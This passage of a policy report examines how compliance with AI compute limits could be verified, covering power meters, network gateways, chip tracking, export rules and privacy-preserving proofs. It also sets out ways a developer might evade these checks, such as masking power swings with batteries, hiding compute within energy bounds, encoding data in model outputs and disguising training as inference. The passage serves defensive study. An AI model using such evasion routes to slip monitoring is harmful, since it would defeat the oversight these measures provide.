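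All of these detection rates come from simulated power readings. The model of training power draws on published measurements, but the researchers built the model of inference themselves and couldn't check it against a real data centre. Some legitimate work might also look like training. Processing a large batch of documents overnight could produce a regular cycle in power use, and so could the chips' power-management system. Permitted fine-tuning also produces a regular cycle, and the meter's readings don't show whether it comes from a small job or a forbidden one.

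A battery could hide the swings in the chips' power use from the meter by charging while the chips communicate and discharging while they calculate, so that the site draws steady power. This wouldn't necessarily be suspicious, because operators may install batteries to protect the electricity grid from the same swings. The verifier could still detect the swings by placing the meter between the battery and the chips, or by putting a second meter on the battery.

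### Why energy doesn't give the amount of computing

A rhythm can reveal that training is taking place, but a compute report must also state how much compute was used. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked how much hidden computing a perfectly accurate energy meter could miss. The answer depends on how much the energy used per operation can vary.

The measured energy use of an A100 ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Most of the difference came from the number format, but the values in the calculation also mattered, because some cause more of the chip's transistors to switch. Even among 16-bit operations, energy use ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

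Suppose a developer declares 10¹⁸ operations in 16-bit format. That work could use between 1.10 and 2.19 million joules. If it actually uses 1.10 million, the developer could use another 1.09 million joules for hidden work, and the verifier couldn't distinguish this from declared work. At 0.51 picojoules per 8-bit operation, the lowest figure assumed, that energy is enough for about 2 × 10¹⁸ hidden operations, twice the declared amount.

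The chip must also have time to do the hidden work. They accounted for this when they calculated the most a developer could hide under conditions increasingly favourable to the verifier.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Most hidden work, as a share of the chip's capacity |
|---|---|
| The energy used and the number format of the declared work | 116% |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from repeating it at a known clock speed | 34% |
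| Also that any hidden work resembles one of two AI workloads they measured | 7.1% |
| Also that the chip was never in its lowest-power idle state | 5.9% |

The first figure can exceed 100% because the table measures capacity in 16-bit operations, and the chip can perform 8-bit operations twice as fast. This figure is an upper limit, and it may be higher than any single workload can reach. In an actual test, though, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity without using more energy than a run with no hidden work.

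The lower limits are difficult to obtain. To lower the limit from 116% to 34%, the verifier has to know the clock speed the developer's chip ran at, because this affects the voltage and therefore the energy per operation. Kimpson and colleagues say no verifier can currently establish that speed. Without it, repeating the declared work leaves the limit at about 100%.

If the 5.9% figure applied to the 10,000 H100s in the example, the developer could hide roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 60 days, nearly a third of the European threshold. At 41%, it could hide about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the threshold. Nobody has shown that the A100 figures apply to H100s or to thousands of chips together, but they are a good reason not to treat an electricity bill as a precise count of operations.

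### Tapping every connection

Network taps check the site's work by monitoring the data that enters and leaves it. A service that answers customers must send those answers out, and a hidden model is of limited use if neither it nor its results can leave. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya et al.) describes a gateway that would record a hash of everything that enters or leaves the cluster.

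1. Inspectors make sure that every connection between the chips and the outside world passes through the gateway. It would normally sit just after the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic.
2. The gateway removes places where the developer could hide a message. Data travels in packets, and each packet has some labels whose values are arbitrary. The gateway replaces these with random values. It also holds packets for a moment and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between them could carry a code.
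3. A processor hashes the contents of the packets and sends the verifier only the hashes. Both sides record the time.
4. The developer keeps the traffic itself for as long as the agreement requires.
5. Later, the verifier selects hashes at random. The developer must supply the matching traffic and the declared workload that produced it to a secure facility, which keeps them confidential and checks the match by recomputation.

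The verifier can check a random sample of records instead of all of them. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, by the same formula as for segments of a training run.

The developer may fear that a gateway supplied by the verifier will leak trade secrets, while the verifier may fear that one supplied by the developer will send false hashes. A chip that both sides trusted would solve this, but neither can easily be sure that the other hasn't tampered with it. An adversary might alter the chip's design, its transistors or its packaging, and a software update couldn't repair the flaw. The paper cites a survey of chip manufacturing which concluded that no single method gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

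Cankaya and colleagues therefore have each side use its own processors and check the other's. They rely on optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre so that each side receives a copy. A splitter has no software to corrupt. The developer can see every hash that leaves the site and recalculate it from its own copy of the traffic. It can also control exactly when the hashes leave, so that the verifier's processor can't send a message through their timing. The verifier uses another splitter to check that the developer hasn't changed the hashes on the way.

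Whoever chose the random values in step 2 could also hide information in them. Each side therefore commits to its own random number with a hash before the two reveal their numbers and combine them. The result is random if at least one side chose its number at random.

### What can still get through

The gateway makes it hard to get the results of hidden training out of the site, but it doesn't prevent the training. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a classification of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, traffic at the boundary wouldn't reveal the training either, because the constant exchange between chips stays on the internal network. Taps on the internal cables could capture some of that exchange, but Cankaya and colleagues leave them to later work. The system architecture that Cankaya drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also relies on devices on the data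 centre's network.

The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. A language model often has several reasonable choices for the next word, and a developer could use these choices to encode a message. Recomputation limits this, but because of small rounding differences, a developer could still hide about 0.1 bits per token, by the paper's estimate. Across 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that would be 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The 10,000 chips in the example would take about 46 days.

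This is a worst case in which every chip is busy and the developer controls every answer. If the secure facility could reproduce answers exactly, the developer would lose nearly all of this freedom. The paper cites software that DeepSeek released in 2026, which reportedly gives identical results each time with little loss of speed. Other leaks are much smaller. For example, a developer could send only about 1,000 bits a day from the 200,000-chip site by faking hardware failures at chosen moments, and an unusual failure rate would expose the deception.

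Nobody has built the gateway yet. The researchers' software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single connection at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times as much. They note that existing network equipment can do similar work at full speed, and they expect that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. Securing the building itself may be harder, because radio signals or messages sent through the power lines would bypass the gateway, and the design relies on other measures to prevent them.

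### Meters inside the chip

A chip with a protected meter could make many of these external devices unnecessary. It could report its clock speed, which would make energy readings more useful, or count operations directly. Shavit's proposal for random snapshots of a chip's memory also depends on this kind of protection.

Rahman and Tajdari list three things a chip would need before a verifier could rely on its telemetry. The operator must not be able to change the readings at their source. The chip must sign each reading with a key built into the hardware, in a way that prevents anyone from replaying old readings. And the system must confirm at start-up that nobody has replaced the monitoring software, for example with a version that labels every workload as inference.

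Today's chips don't meet these requirements. Monfared and colleagues say that the H100 has no sealed log, and that someone who controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress its counters. Nvidia offers a confidential computing mode that protects a customer's data from the machine's owner, but researchers have found inexpensive ways to break it, and Nvidia doesn't claim that it withstands advanced physical attacks. In late 2026, Kimpson, Baker and Graham wrote that tamper-resistant readings and trustworthy monitoring firmware "do not yet exist".

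A new chip design would also leave the millions of chips already in data centres unchanged. Updated firmware might reach some of them sooner, but it would be a weaker safeguard on chips that lack the hardware to protect it.

An imperfect meter could still be useful to a regulator that oversees domestic companies. A company that tampered with it would risk prosecution, and the regulator could compare the meter's readings with the cloud company's records. Rival states, however, would have to agree on who designs and manufactures the meter. China, for instance, would have little reason to trust a secret key inside an American chip, and the United States would have the same doubts about a Chinese one. External sensors and splitters avoid this problem because each side can bring its own, but they require inspectors at the site.

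## Looking for data centres and training runs that nobody declared

Inspectors can attach sensors only at sites they know about. To rule out a secret training run, a verifier must also be confident that no other sites exist, which is harder than checking a declaration. The verifier can check a declared run by counting chips, comparing records and repeating segments of the training. If there is no hidden site, there is nothing to examine, and a verifier who finds nothing may have looked in the wrong places.

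A search that finds nothing is evidence that there is no hidden site, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find one. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has a hidden site. If the search would find such a site 60% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 9%. If it would find the site only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 17%. Verifiers can't easily measure a search's success rate, because they don't know how many hidden sites they have missed.

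The available methods rely on different traces of a site. The sizes and times below are rough estimates based on how each method works, not results of trials.

| Method | What it can reveal | Smallest site it could plausibly find | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing chips from factory to owner | Chips missing from the records | As many chips as the records' margin of error | Probably months for a full count |
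| Location checks | A chip that has moved or stopped answering | One chip | Seconds for a reply, longer to investigate silence |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Large rentals by restricted or unknown users | About 760 H100s under a new American rule | Before the rental starts, if the records are honest |
| Satellite and thermal images | Construction, power lines, cooling equipment and heat | Probably tens of megawatts, or tens of thousands of chips | Months, while the site is being built |
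| Grid data | Unexplained electricity demand | Perhaps 5 megawatts, or about 4,000 chips | About one billing period |
| Interviews and intelligence | Plans, purchases and people | No fixed minimum, but few people know about a small site | Unpredictable |

Three major reports differ on how small a data centre has to be before verifiers can ignore it. Baker and colleagues design their scheme for thousands of high-end chips running for several months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several sites of, for example, 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led team of Harack, Trager and colleagues makes the worst-case assumption that splitting a training run across many sites carries almost no penalty, so verifiers have to cover small data centres too.

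### Counting chips from the factory

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret buildings. Few companies make advanced chips, so a verifier can count the chips at the factory and follow them from there. Every hidden site needs chips, so this method still works if a developer uses an ordinary warehouse or spreads the chips over many places.

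The verifier adds up all the chips that factories have produced, subtracts those it can locate and those it knows are destroyed, and treats the remainder as possibly hidden. Suppose the total is 5 million H100-class chips and the verifier can't locate 1% of them. That leaves 50,000 chips. At 40% utilisation for 90 days, they could perform:

50,000 chips × 7.776 × 10⁶ seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.40 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

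This is one and a half times the threshold in the Californian and New York laws, so records that are 99% complete can't rule out a run above it. The next table gives the minimum number of missing chips needed to reach a threshold, and their share of the 5 million.

| Threshold | Hidden run of 90 days | Hidden run of one year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,500 chips (0.65%) | 8,000 chips (0.16%) |
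| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,250 chips (0.065%) | 800 chips (0.016%) |

The percentages have to shrink as the world's stock of chips grows. Epoch AI counted 15 million H100 equivalents in early 2026, and 8,000 missing chips would be only 0.05% of that total.

This calculation assumes the worst case. Most missing chips would probably be the result of clerical errors or be scattered among universities and small companies. To use all 50,000 in one place, a state would have to collect them, find roughly 65 megawatts of power and hire people to run the site, and each step would add to the risk of discovery. The count sets an upper limit on hidden computing, and the other methods help show whether anyone is close to that limit.

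Inspectors could draw serial numbers at random from the factory's list and ask to see those chips, rather than visit every chip. If 0.16% were missing, about 1,900 draws would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. But the sample would contain only about three missing chips on average, compared with one or two if half as many were missing because of honest record-keeping errors. Showing that too many are missing would therefore take a much larger sample or an investigation of each case.

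Scrapped chips are another weak point, because an owner could report working chips as scrapped. If operators retire 2% of the 5 million chips in a year, that is 100,000 chips, twice the number missing in the example. The verifier would therefore need to see the remains. An unusually high failure rate at one company would be a warning sign.

Export licences are a poor way for a verifier to count the chips in a country, because licensed chips may not have been delivered. By 11 May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to records that Lau and colleagues describe, but none had shipped as of that month.

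A count that relies on American suppliers also omits chips made elsewhere. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall opinion column by a former congressman, says Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips within China in the first half of 2026. The column gives no source, and each chip may be less powerful than an H100, but even a tenth of that number would exceed the 50,000 chips in the example. Verifying an agreement between the United States and China would therefore require access to Chinese factories as well as Nvidia's sales records.

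### Checking where a chip is

Once inspectors have located a chip, they need to know whether it moves. The low-technology approach in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* is to visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. This could begin immediately, but governments would have to admit foreign inspectors. There is some precedent for sharing locations, at least. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

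A remote check of a chip's location would measure how quickly the chip answers. A server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key built into its hardware. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a valid answer within two milliseconds of sending the number, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. An answer from Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 30 milliseconds. Delaying the answer can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

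The main weakness is that someone could extract the chip's key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* warns that they could then fake the chip's location, for example by having another device respond from the approved site. A smuggler could also leave the chip disconnected. The verifier would then have to treat any chip that stops responding as suspicious, although chips that haven't been smuggled also stop responding when they fail or lose power.

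Signed answers would also expose dummy servers like those in the alleged Super Micro scheme, because a replica couldn't sign with the missing chip's key.

### Asking who rents the chips

A remote customer can use a chip for forbidden work even if the chip stays where it should be. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Chinese companies that couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced chips appeared to be free to rent them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly because data centres there served Chinese customers.

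The US Bureau of Industry and Security issued an interim rule in November to restrict this practice (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know their chips are for a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At the speed Meta achieved, that many H100s would need a little over a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP.

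Exporters have to keep records of the data centre's identity checks, including who ultimately owns its customers, to show that they didn't know of a forbidden use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that if the data centre can't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that suppliers may have to learn about their customers' customers, because the rule also covers access through intermediaries.

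Some data centres provide only space, power and cooling for servers that belong to their tenants. Mondaq (2026) advises the operators of such data centres to find out which chips they house, who owns them, who uses them and what for. This matters for verification because Baker and colleagues note that an undeclared cluster may occupy part of a data centre that the verifier already knows about.

A customer could spread a training run across many data centres, renting fewer than 760 chips at each. The rule adds up capacity at sites that share workloads, so it should count the run as a whole. But if competing cloud companies own the sites, it would probably take something like the central body that Seferis and Fist propose to notice the connection. Shell companies with no clear business would be a warning sign.

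The rule depends on where a customer comes from, so a company from an unrestricted country could train the world's largest model without triggering it. Under an agreement that limited training everywhere, cloud companies would have to check all their large customers, but a rival state could tell its own cloud companies not to report.

### Finding the building

Satellites can photograph a site without anyone's permission. The images can show construction, new power lines and rows of cooling equipment, and thermal images can show the heat the site gives off. At 1.3 kilowatts per H100, including cooling, a site with 50,000 chips would use about 65 megawatts and would be hard to disguise as something small. A site with 5,000 chips would use about 6.5 megawatts. Factories use that much too, and an existing industrial building might already have the necessary power supply.

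Even a clear satellite image doesn't show what the computers are doing. Harack and colleagues think such methods can reveal another state's activities in broad terms, such as its investments in computing and power, but can't reliably reveal the details of its computations. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

Grid records could reveal smaller sites. A utility might notice a warehouse that draws 5 megawatts day and night, enough for about 4,000 H100s. But Baker and colleagues expect chips to be easier to account for than power, because many businesses use electricity and relatively few use thousands of AI chips. The method also depends on honest utilities. A state could alter the records or build its own generators, although fuel deliveries and waste heat might then reveal the site.

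### People who know

Large secret projects need builders, technicians, engineers and people to buy the equipment, any of whom could reveal the project. If each person has an independent 1% chance of doing so in a year, the chance that at least one does is 87% with 200 people and under 10% with ten. Assuming independence overstates the chance of detection. Baker and colleagues say that how well whistleblower programmes work depends on the loyalty of the people involved as well as their number.

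Inspectors could interview staff separately about their work and look for inconsistencies. Better lie detection might help, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse it. Like *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements*, they favour interviews partly because arms-control inspectors have experience with them.

Intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept messages and break into computers without the target state's cooperation. Their evidence may lead to the most productive inspections, because it can point to a particular building. But an agency often can't publish its evidence without exposing its sources and methods, so other countries may not believe the accusation. Spying on a treaty partner can also damage the trust that the treaty needs.

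### How well anyone tracks chips now

Recent American experience suggests that current records are far less accurate than the chip count above. The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that was a major Nvidia customer. It is accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Pereira (2026), in *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, reports that the company denies this.

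Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) gives the official chronology. American authorities opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to it the next month. In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List. The listed companies need licences for goods under American export controls, and the government will normally refuse to grant them.

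The case took about two years from investigation to listing, while a large training run typically takes two to six months. Some of that delay may have been institutional. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents had been investigating for months when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then passed to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. But even a faster inquiry could easily have finished after a training run ended.

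The effect of the listing is also disputed. In Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, former official Chris McGuire argues that it will hardly affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips because Commerce left out a designation that would extend the controls to goods made abroad. According to the article, however, a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced AI chips.

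Nvidia has begun to require some location checks itself. On 30 November it announced that specialist cloud companies outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 processors. That is under 1% of Epoch AI's worldwide total, although the two figures use slightly different units. The software estimates location from server measurements and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Because the cloud company runs it on its own machines, it protects better against careless resale than against deliberate deception by the company.

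The Chip Security Act would require some form of check on exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The department could choose location signals or periodic audits. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that audits must be random or at very short notice, since an owner who knows the date can return the chips before the auditors arrive. The objection is sound, and the department could address it in its regulations.

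Whether location signals are practical is disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't confirm his account.

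Another objection is that tracking could drive customers to other suppliers. The Townhall column compares the chip bills to satellite export rules from 1998, after which foreign manufacturers marketed satellites without American parts. If chip buyers switched to foreign suppliers, the United States would lose sales, and its records would cover a shrinking share of the world's chips. This risk is a reason to seek the same checks from other manufacturers, though China has little incentive to agree to them on its own.

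The bill hadn't become law by 4 December, but its chances had improved greatly. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. If it passes, the deadline for the new mechanism will probably fall in late 2027. Under the March text, the requirement applies when a chip is exported or changes hands abroad, so it wouldn't cover chips inside the United States or those already in foreign data centres.

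### Many small sites

A developer could divide the 50,000 missing chips among ten sites of 5,000. Each site would use about 6.5 megawatts, which is probably too little to stand out in satellite images. Communication between the sites used to be the obstacle. A model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and ordinary connections can't exchange that much between cities after every training step. But some methods let each site train separately for a while before combining the results. If the sites exchanged complete copies of the model only once a day, a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send a copy in about 11 minutes.

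Researchers disagree about how much learning such a run loses. Harack and colleagues assume the loss is very small, but they do so to make their proposals robust, not to forecast it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* predicts that companies will keep using a few large data centres where this is allowed. Only a ban would give them a strong reason to spread training out and hide it, so today's training patterns are a poor guide to how a violator would behave.

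More sites also mean more leases, staff and network connections. If a verifier has an independent 10% chance of finding each of ten sites, it has a 65% chance of finding at least one. Spreading out therefore helps the developer only if each small site is much harder to find than one large site would be. Regular large data transfers between apparently unrelated buildings would be a sign that they belong together. Splitting the missing chips among several buildings does not change the chip count.

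### Reinforcement learning that looks like inference

Reinforcement learning poses a different problem. Most of its computing can go into generating attempts at tasks, which is inference and can run on chips the verifier knows about. A developer could describe this work as serving customers and use hidden chips only to update the model's weights.

Suppose the developer trains the model on one in every 20 tokens it generates. Updates then make up 6 of every 46 operations, or 13%, by the formula given earlier for this stage. If the 50,000 hidden chips did only updates, the total compute could be nearly eight times the 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that those chips can perform. A limit on missing chips that looked safe for pre-training would then be far too loose.

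However, the developer would need about 330,000 declared chips for the full 90 days to generate the attempts, assuming the same speed per chip, and more if generation runs slower than training. Inspectors might notice that so many chips were serving customers nobody could identify. The developer would also need a capable model to start from, either its own declared one or one that somebody else had released.

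Monitoring known sites closely would limit the benefit. If verifiers could account for 95% of the work on a million declared chips, the unexplained rest would equal the work of 50,000 chips, no more than the hidden stock in the example. But the energy measurements discussed earlier are too imprecise to guarantee 95%, so verifiers would need better recomputation or meters that a developer can't falsify.

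*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* also suggests limiting how much data can enter or leave small groups of chips, such as groups of 128. The limit would let text through but would be too low for the constant exchange of data between groups in ordinary training. It would be less effective against reinforcement learning, because the model's attempts are text and could pass through. The developer would still have to keep sending the updated model back to the declared chips. At 100 kilobytes a second, sending the 810-gigabyte model would take about 94 days, and regularly erasing the chips' memory would force the developer to restart the transfer. Smaller models and compressed updates would get through much faster, so it is unclear how long the limit would stay effective.

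Better algorithms and faster chips will also reduce how many chips a hidden project needs. Baker and colleagues conclude that verifiers probably can't prevent violations of a fixed compute limit indefinitely. They think verifiers should instead monitor the most advanced models long enough for others to understand the new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. If that took longer than expected, governments could limit chip production, though Baker and colleagues describe this as costly.

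## Proving a report without giving away secrets

Repeated training steps, sensors and inspections give a verifier better evidence than the developer's word, but they can also expose things the developer wants to keep private. How much they expose depends on how detailed the evidence is.

A total for training compute mainly reveals a company's budget and ambitions. At the price of $7 million per 10²⁵ FLOP that Erben and colleagues give, a competitor could estimate that a reported 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $70 million. A competitor that can guess the parameter count could also estimate how much text the developer used. A breakdown of compute reveals research priorities. For example, if reinforcement learning rose from 10% to 30% of a company's compute between two reports, rivals might conclude that the method was working and copy it. Detailed logs are the most sensitive because they can reveal the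 model's architecture, its training data and customers' conversations.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding the model's size, hardware and training compute. Anthropic's McCandlish made a similar case in 2026 for redacting METR's review. But the case for secrecy is much stronger for a workload log than for an annual total, because outsiders already have some information about company totals. Epoch AI publishes outside estimates of the compute that five leading developers use for research and for inference, and Anthropic disclosed its own spending in its stock-market filing.

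Collecting the records also creates a security risk, because a regulator's database would put every developer's secrets in one place for spies to target. In 2015, for example, the United States disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. A regulator can reduce the risk by leaving detailed records with the developer and keeping only their hashes.

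Harack and colleagues describe a "transparency-security tradeoff", in which a state believes that proving its compliance would make it less secure. They assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, so inspecting a data centre could expose military and intelligence secrets as well as trade secrets.

The available remedies differ in what they reveal and in what both sides have to rely on.

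| Remedy | What the verifier learns | What both sides rely on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal confidentiality | Everything in the report | Officials and their computer security | Small |
| Rounded or delayed public figures | An approximate or old figure | The developer's calculation | Less useful information |
| Hash commitments opened on challenge | Everything in the opened records | The hash function and honest original records | Storage |
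| Sealed environment | An agreed answer | Their own computers and the barriers around the room | Duplicate computers and constant guarding |
| Hardware-protected execution | The output of an agreed program | The chipmaker and the chip's physical security | Small on chips that support it |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That a statement is true | The proof software and a link to the real chips | A great deal of extra computing |

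### Legal protection

The simplest way to protect a company's secrets is to require officials to keep its report confidential. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, request only the data they strictly need and delete it when they no longer need it. In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act lets people request federal records but exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court held in 2019 that this exemption covers information a company keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. A compute report would probably qualify if the agency promised confidentiality. Hackers could still steal the report even if officials followed these rules.

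Companies can also publish less exact figures. A company could report only that a model used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, which would show that the model had passed the European threshold without revealing the company's budget. Publishing a figure a year late would remove much of its commercial value, but would also make it useless in a slowdown, when companies want to know what their rivals are doing now.

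A developer can instead prepare one version for the regulator and another for the public. California's frontier AI law lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years. But redactions tend to remove the details a reader needs to check the claim. Missing details were already a common reason readers couldn't verify the claims in Chaudhury's audit. If a developer published a hash of the full version next to the redacted one, the regulator could at least confirm later that it had received the same document.

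### Opening only some records

Hash commitments let a developer keep its records private until a verifier asks for particular ones. Random sampling limits how much the verifier sees. With the 299 checks needed to catch cheating in 1% of the records, as calculated earlier, the verifier would see 0.3% of a set of 100,000. A developer that can't produce a requested record must fail the check, because otherwise it could hide cheating by claiming to have lost the incriminating records.

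A hash doesn't reveal what kind of record it represents, so the verifier may not know which hashes to choose. Cankaya suggests that the developer publish simple labels, for example that one range of hashes belongs to a customer's answer and another to a file download. The verifier doesn't have to trust the labels, because it can later check them against the records.

Showing the verifier a small sample of records protects a developer's secrets only if the secrets are spread across many records. A single checkpoint contains the whole model, so a developer won't hand over even one. The verifier needs a way to check a checkpoint without seeing it.

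### A sealed environment

In a sealed environment, computers examine the secret records and release only an agreed answer, such as whether they found a violation. Cankaya's design puts this environment inside the developer's data centre, cut off from other networks:

1. The verifier sends in the hashes of the records it wants to check, over a link that carries data in one direction only.
2. The developer supplies the records. Optical splitters send identical copies to at least three small clusters, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party.
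3. Each cluster matches the records to the hashes, repeats the computation and checks whether it obeyed the rules.
4. The clusters compare their answers and release one only if they all agree.
5. The developer controls when the answer leaves, and the verifier checks that it leaves unchanged, as with the hashes from the network gateway.

Neither side has to trust the other's chips, but each will find it hard to secure even its own, because fast AI chips and their software are very complex. Cankaya proposes putting a small, simple computer in charge of each cluster. This computer gives the fast chips the inputs to a calculation but not the result the developer claimed, so a compromised chip can't pass the test by repeating that result.

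Some information can still leak. The verifier's cluster could disagree on purpose, and each disagreement would give the verifier at least one bit of information, equivalent to one yes-or-no answer. Cankaya suggests agreeing on a maximum rate of disagreements and investigating if they exceed it. A verifier could also narrow the possible range of a run's total compute about a thousandfold by asking ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions, so both sides should agree on the list of questions as well as the form of the answers.

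The environment would contain model weights and customer data alongside programmable machines that the verifier controls, so leaking even a few bits could matter. But it might fill only three server racks, which are much easier to guard than a whole data centre. Harack and colleagues propose a jointly verified data centre where the parties would run such private computations. Sharing one site would leave fewer places to guard, but the developer would have to send its secrets there.

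Arms-control researchers have built simpler systems of this kind. One, called CIVET, analyses radiation measurements from a nuclear warhead and shows inspectors only a pass or fail. But according to Cankaya, researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A sealed environment for AI has to repeat parts of a model's training or inference, so Cankaya relies on duplicate machines instead of one trusted chip.

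Cankaya thinks governments and companies would accept a complete verification system only if it cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. These are targets for a draft design that nobody has tested in full. A domestic regulator could start with something much simpler, such as an accredited auditor who works on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement.

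### Hardware-protected execution

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The processor then signs a statement identifying the program. A developer could run an agreed checking program on its secret records this way, and the verifier would receive the answer and the signed statement. This would be much cheaper than a sealed room because suitable chips are already on sale.

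The protection has failed repeatedly. Monfared and colleagues cite attacks on Intel's and AMD's versions that exploited the processors' internal design or disturbed their voltage, and the low-cost attacks on Nvidia's version. In compute verification, the party that might cheat also owns the machine and can attack it in private for months.

As with meters inside chips, the threat of prosecution may partly make up for this weakness within one country. But Cankaya doubts that rival states would rely on a commercial chipmaker to resist pressure from a foreign government or its own.

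### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would make the sealed room unnecessary, because the verifier's machines would never handle the secret data. Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball, and Ben, who can't tell these colours apart, doubts that the balls differ. Ben holds them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and asks Anna whether he did. If she were guessing, her chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. Once she does so, Ben is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

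To prove something about a computer program, the developer turns each step of the calculation into equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy them all, without revealing the numbers. Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the program. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At 40% utilisation, the pass itself would take less than half a second, so the proof took almost 2,000 times as long. This may be practical for a small sample, since 299 such proofs would take about 67 chip-hours.

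Training is harder to prove because the proof must also cover the backward pass and the updates to the parameters. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proving a training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000. Existing systems also convert the model's numbers for exact arithmetic, while AI chips round as they calculate, so the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. Most systems also reveal the model's architecture.

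In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argued that a different design could avoid these problems. Peigné-Lefebvre works at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab in Paris, and the other two at LIP6, a computer science laboratory at Sorbonne University. Their design has four stages:

1. Before training, the developer writes a private specification of one training step. It describes the model's layers, every operation, the number formats, the order of additions and how the program selects data. The developer publishes a single hash that covers the specification, the starting parameters and the dataset.
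2. During training, the developer hashes six sets of intermediate results in each layer at every step and links these hashes in a chain. A network tap separately hashes the traffic between servers.
3. The auditor signs the end of the chain, which prevents later changes, and then reveals a random number that it committed to before training. This number determines which steps, layers and results to check.
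4. The developer reruns those parts from saved parameters and gives the results to a public checking program on its own machines. The program compares them with the hashes, checks a sample of the arithmetic, including the chips' rounding, and produces a proof. The auditor receives the proof but none of the parameters, data or specification.

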